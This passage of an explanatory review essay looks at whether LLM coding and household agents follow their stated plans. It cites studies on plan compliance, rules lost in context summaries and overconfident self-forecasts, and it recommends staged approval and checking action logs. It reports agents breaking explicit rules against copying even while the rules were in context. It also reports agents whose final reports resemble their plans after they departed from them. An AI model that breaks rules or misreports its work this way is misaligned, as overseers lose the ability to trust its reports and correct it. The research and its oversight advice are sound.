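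One remedy is to keep the plan outside the model. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a system that gives each move of the Towers of Hanoi puzzle to a separate agent and settles it by a vote. The system made over a million moves without a mistake. No agent had a long history to lose track of or copy errors from.

Agents doing real work can't always discard their history, and may do better by keeping it. *The Cost of Failure* (2026) reports that inserting failed actions into an agent's history lowered its later success by about 6 points in ALFWorld, a simulated household described in text. But *LEAF* (2026), which tested newer models controlling robots, found that failures can be useful. GPT-6 Astra succeeded 62% of the time when it retried tasks without memory of earlier attempts, and 86% with it. The figures for Opus 5.5 were 58% and 79%. These results measure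 success rather than whether the models followed a plan, but they show that errors in the context don't necessarily make a capable model perform worse.

The difference probably depends on whether the errors give the agent useful information. A failed grasp may show that an object is heavier than it looks, but a wrong sum on turn 40 doesn't help the agent work out which number to add on turn 41. *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (2026) also notes that the original evidence for self-conditioning came from invented histories with no environment. In a real environment, a bad edit stays in the file even after the record of it is deleted from the agent's history.

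### Following plans for software tasks

In *From Plan to Action*, Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026) examined 21,120 attempts by SWE-agent to fix reported bugs in real software. The agent ran on GPT-5 mini, DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 or Devstral-small. Its standard instructions contained a four-step plan: find the relevant code, write a test that reproduces the bug, fix the bug, and test the fix.

Devstral-small usually took all four of the plan's steps in order and added others. GPT-5 mini often skipped reproducing the bug, especially when the bug was easy. The DeepSeek models skipped steps or changed their order more often.

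Liu and colleagues then removed the plan. Devstral-small mostly took the same four steps anyway and fixed only slightly fewer bugs, so its high compliance is weak evidence that the plan had been guiding it. The DeepSeek models had followed the plan less closely, but without it they did little more than find and edit code, and they fixed far fewer bugs. How closely an agent follows a plan therefore may not show how much the plan influences it.

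When Liu and colleagues told the agents to fix the bug before reproducing it, Devstral-small still tended to reproduce it first. Removing a step from the plan often hurt performance more than removing the whole plan, but part of this effect has little to do with planning. For example, DeepSeek-R1 issued malformed commands in 349 of 497 tasks when its plan lacked the reproduction step.

Repeating the standard plan every five steps raised the success rates of all four models. It clearly improved compliance only for DeepSeek-V3.

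In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026) had agents using DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Qwen3.6-35B and Gemma-4-26B write their own plans. A program then checked whether each agent carried out, in the declared order, every step that the program could match to an action. Agents could take other actions in between. On software bugs, they followed their plans by this measure in 25%, 24% and 12% of attempts, respectively.

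These figures are rough. The program's agreement with human judges was only about 0.3 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and two human judges agreed with each other no better. The scoring is also strict, because a single missed step counts as failure. On a set of web tasks, DeepSeek-V4-Flash kept 39% of plans with four or five steps, 31% with six or seven, and 10% with eight to ten. An agent with an 80% chance of carrying out each step would keep about 41% of four-step plans, 21% of seven-step plans and 11% of ten-step plans. So most of the decline could come from the strict scoring, as with the ten-step plans in the previous section, rather than from the agent losing track of long plans. In ALFWorld, Qwen3.6-35B and Gemma-4-26B kept so few of their longer plans that strict scoring alone doesn't explain the decline.

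Writing a plan made little difference to success. DeepSeek-V4-Flash fixed 38% of the bugs without a plan and 36% with one. Of the other two models, one gained four percentage points and the other gained nothing. Making the agent follow its plan step by step helped more. In ALFWorld, DeepSeek-V4-Flash succeeded 48% of the time when it had the plan in its context, and 84% when software split the task into subgoals and gave it them in order. The paper's headline figure of 92% comes from a method that tries several plans and picks the best result, which gives the agent extra chances. This software controls the agent much more tightly than the filter in the 1988 robot design, which only screened new options against existing plans.

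Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, studied developers' everyday sessions with coding agents, mostly Claude Code. In the 2,646 sessions with a usable plan, agents never carried out 27.7% of their stated steps on average. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich matched steps to actions only by broad type, such as reading, editing or running commands, so an agent that planned to edit one file but edited another would count as having followed its plan. On the other hand, about a fifth of the "planned steps" their software extracted were not in the agents' text.

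How far an agent departed from its plan did not predict whether the developer later changed or removed the agent's code. That makes sense if many departures are responses to what the agent finds in the code. Such responses are not strictly plan-action gaps, but neither this study nor Oota and colleagues' separates them from lapses. In Sinha and colleagues' adding task, any departure is a lapse, because nothing in the task could give a model a good reason to depart from the plan.

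### What survives a summary

When an agent's history approaches the limit of its context window, the software usually asks the model to summarise the work so far, deletes the history, and continues from the summary. This is called compaction. *Wait...what was I doing?* (2026) describes the summary as a prediction of what the rest of the session will need. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) adds that each new summary builds on the last one, so repeated compaction can only lose more information.

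Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, tested whether summaries preserve the rules an agent was given. Their agents had to rebuild existing programs under three rules: no copying the original, no using the internet, and no writing something derived from the original. Although the models were explicitly asked to include constraints that should persist, summaries by GPT-5.3-Codex left out an average of 2.73 of the three rules, those by GPT-5.4 left out 1.76, and those by Claude Opus 4.6 left out 0.51.

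Across models, the average number of rules lost rose from 0.92 in the first summary to 1.93 in the tenth. Some of that rise may come from a change in the mix of models, because the models that summarise most often produce most of the later summaries.

They also examined 269 instructions developers had given in 44 real sessions. The next summary kept 81% of them. It lost 6% of the instructions about what to build, but 36% of those about how to work and 37% of those about what to leave alone. The woman with the parcel could still keep the instruction "drive north" after forgetting the facts. A coding agent, by contrast, can recover the facts by rereading its files, but may permanently lose an instruction given only in conversation.

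In these experiments, agents began cheating before the first summary, while the rules were still in their context, so an agent doesn't have to lose a rule to break it. Salle and colleagues suggest that breaking a rule may even lead to its loss, since an agent already breaking it has little incentive to restate it in the summary.

### Forecasting success

An agent that knew how often its plans failed could allow for those failures, as a sophisticated planner does. *Blind Spots* (2026) asked models to estimate their chance of completing command-line tasks before they began. On one set of tasks, the estimates were too high by an average of 13 percentage points for GLM-5.2, 22 for Tmax-9B and 38 for Qwen3.5-9B. On a harder set, all three models lowered their estimates, but the estimates were still too high.

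Agents can remain overconfident even after finishing a task. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026) reports that a Gemini model estimated a 77% chance that it had succeeded on tasks where the success rate was 22%. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) found that several leading models became more overconfident as they worked through multi-step tasks. Most could still tell easier tasks from harder ones better than chance. Their choices were also roughly rational given their forecasts, so better forecasts should lead to better choices. Experience of failure reduced overconfidence in only some models.

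These are forecasts of whether the agent will succeed, not whether it will follow its plan. GPT-5 mini often skipped a planned step and still fixed the bug. Researchers could test whether an agent can predict its own actions by asking it for the probability that it will carry out each planned step, then checking the log.

### Telling the causes apart

An agent that departs from its plan may have lost the plan from its context, run out of computation, or never used the plan to choose its actions. Researchers can check whether the plan was still in the context, an advantage they lack when studying people.

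If the plan was no longer in the agent's context, researchers can put it back and run the step again. If it was still there, repeating it just before the action may still help, which would suggest that the agent had stopped using it. A fair test also needs a version with unrelated text of the same length, since extra text can worsen performance. Serval ran this comparison for the running count, and the correct count helped more than neutral text did.

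If an agent fails because its search was cut short, more computation should help, as thinking did in Sinha and colleagues' experiment. Agents can also run out of steps. When Oota and colleagues' software made agents follow plans of 10 to 13 steps in ALFWorld, the agents completed about 80% of the steps within their budget but finished the whole plan in only 30% to 41% of tasks. Repeating the test with a larger budget would show how much of this shortfall came from running out of steps.

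Researchers can test whether a plan guides an agent's actions at all by replacing it with a different one. If the agent does the same thing under both plans, neither was guiding it. Devstral-small came close to acting the same way under different plans, because it kept reproducing bugs first.

A model can state a plan and fail to follow it in its next action. *PACT* (2026) collected 23 cases in which a model operating a phone stated a valid next step and then opened an app that didn't fit it. With the plan held fixed, the same model got the action right in 13 cases on a new attempt. After training in which the wrong actions were rewritten to match the plans, it got all 23 right. Some improvement on a second attempt was likely anyway, because the researchers had chosen cases where the model failed. Forgetting can't explain the original failures, because the plan was still in the context. *LLMs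 are Greedy Agents* (Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) calls a similar failure the "knowing-doing gap". In simple choice problems and noughts and crosses, models failed to act on what they knew, and training them by trial and error on their own written reasoning narrowed the gap.

### Approving a plan in advance

Many coding agents can show the user a plan and wait for approval before starting. By reading the plan, the user can catch a misunderstanding early or refuse a step that should never happen, but learns much less about what the agent will do next.

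In Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich's sessions, agents stated a median of about six planned steps and took a median of about 59 actions. Even an agent that followed its plan perfectly would therefore have chosen most of its actions without specific approval. The plan is also evidence of what the agent will do only to the extent that the agent would have acted differently without it. A user who has watched an agent do twenty similar jobs may learn more from those jobs than from its latest plan.

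The user shouldn't want the agent to follow the plan whatever happens, because the agent often writes it before reading the code and may then find a better way, as the house seller did. In some of Liu and colleagues' tasks, agents wrote a faulty test because the plan included reproducing the bug, then kept failing that test. Without the plan, the same models skipped the test and fixed the bug. It makes more sense to decide beforehand which departures matter. Reading files in a different order is harmless, but deleting data should require new approval.

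Summaries tend to omit prohibitions such as "don't touch the database". The user can put such a rule in a file that the software adds to the context after every summary. Denying the agent access to the database is safer, since it works even if the agent remembers the rule and ignores it.

Another option is to approve the work in stages. *Do They Do as They Are Told?* (2026) cites research in which experienced developers kept control of coding agents through staged plans and continuous supervision. Shorter stages limit how far the agent can go before someone checks its work, though they don't make any single step more reliable.

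That check should use the log of actions, not just the agent's report. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found that final reports mentioned only about one action in eleven. When agents had kept to their plans, the reports tended to match what they had done, but the further agents had departed from their plans, the more the reports resembled the plans. Part of this pattern is built into the measure, because if the log contains the whole plan in order, a report can't match the plan better than it matches the log. But the measure doesn't require reports to match the plan better once an agent has abandoned it, and in the sessions with the largest departures they usually did. A user who approved the plan and read only the report could easily conclude that the agent had followed it.
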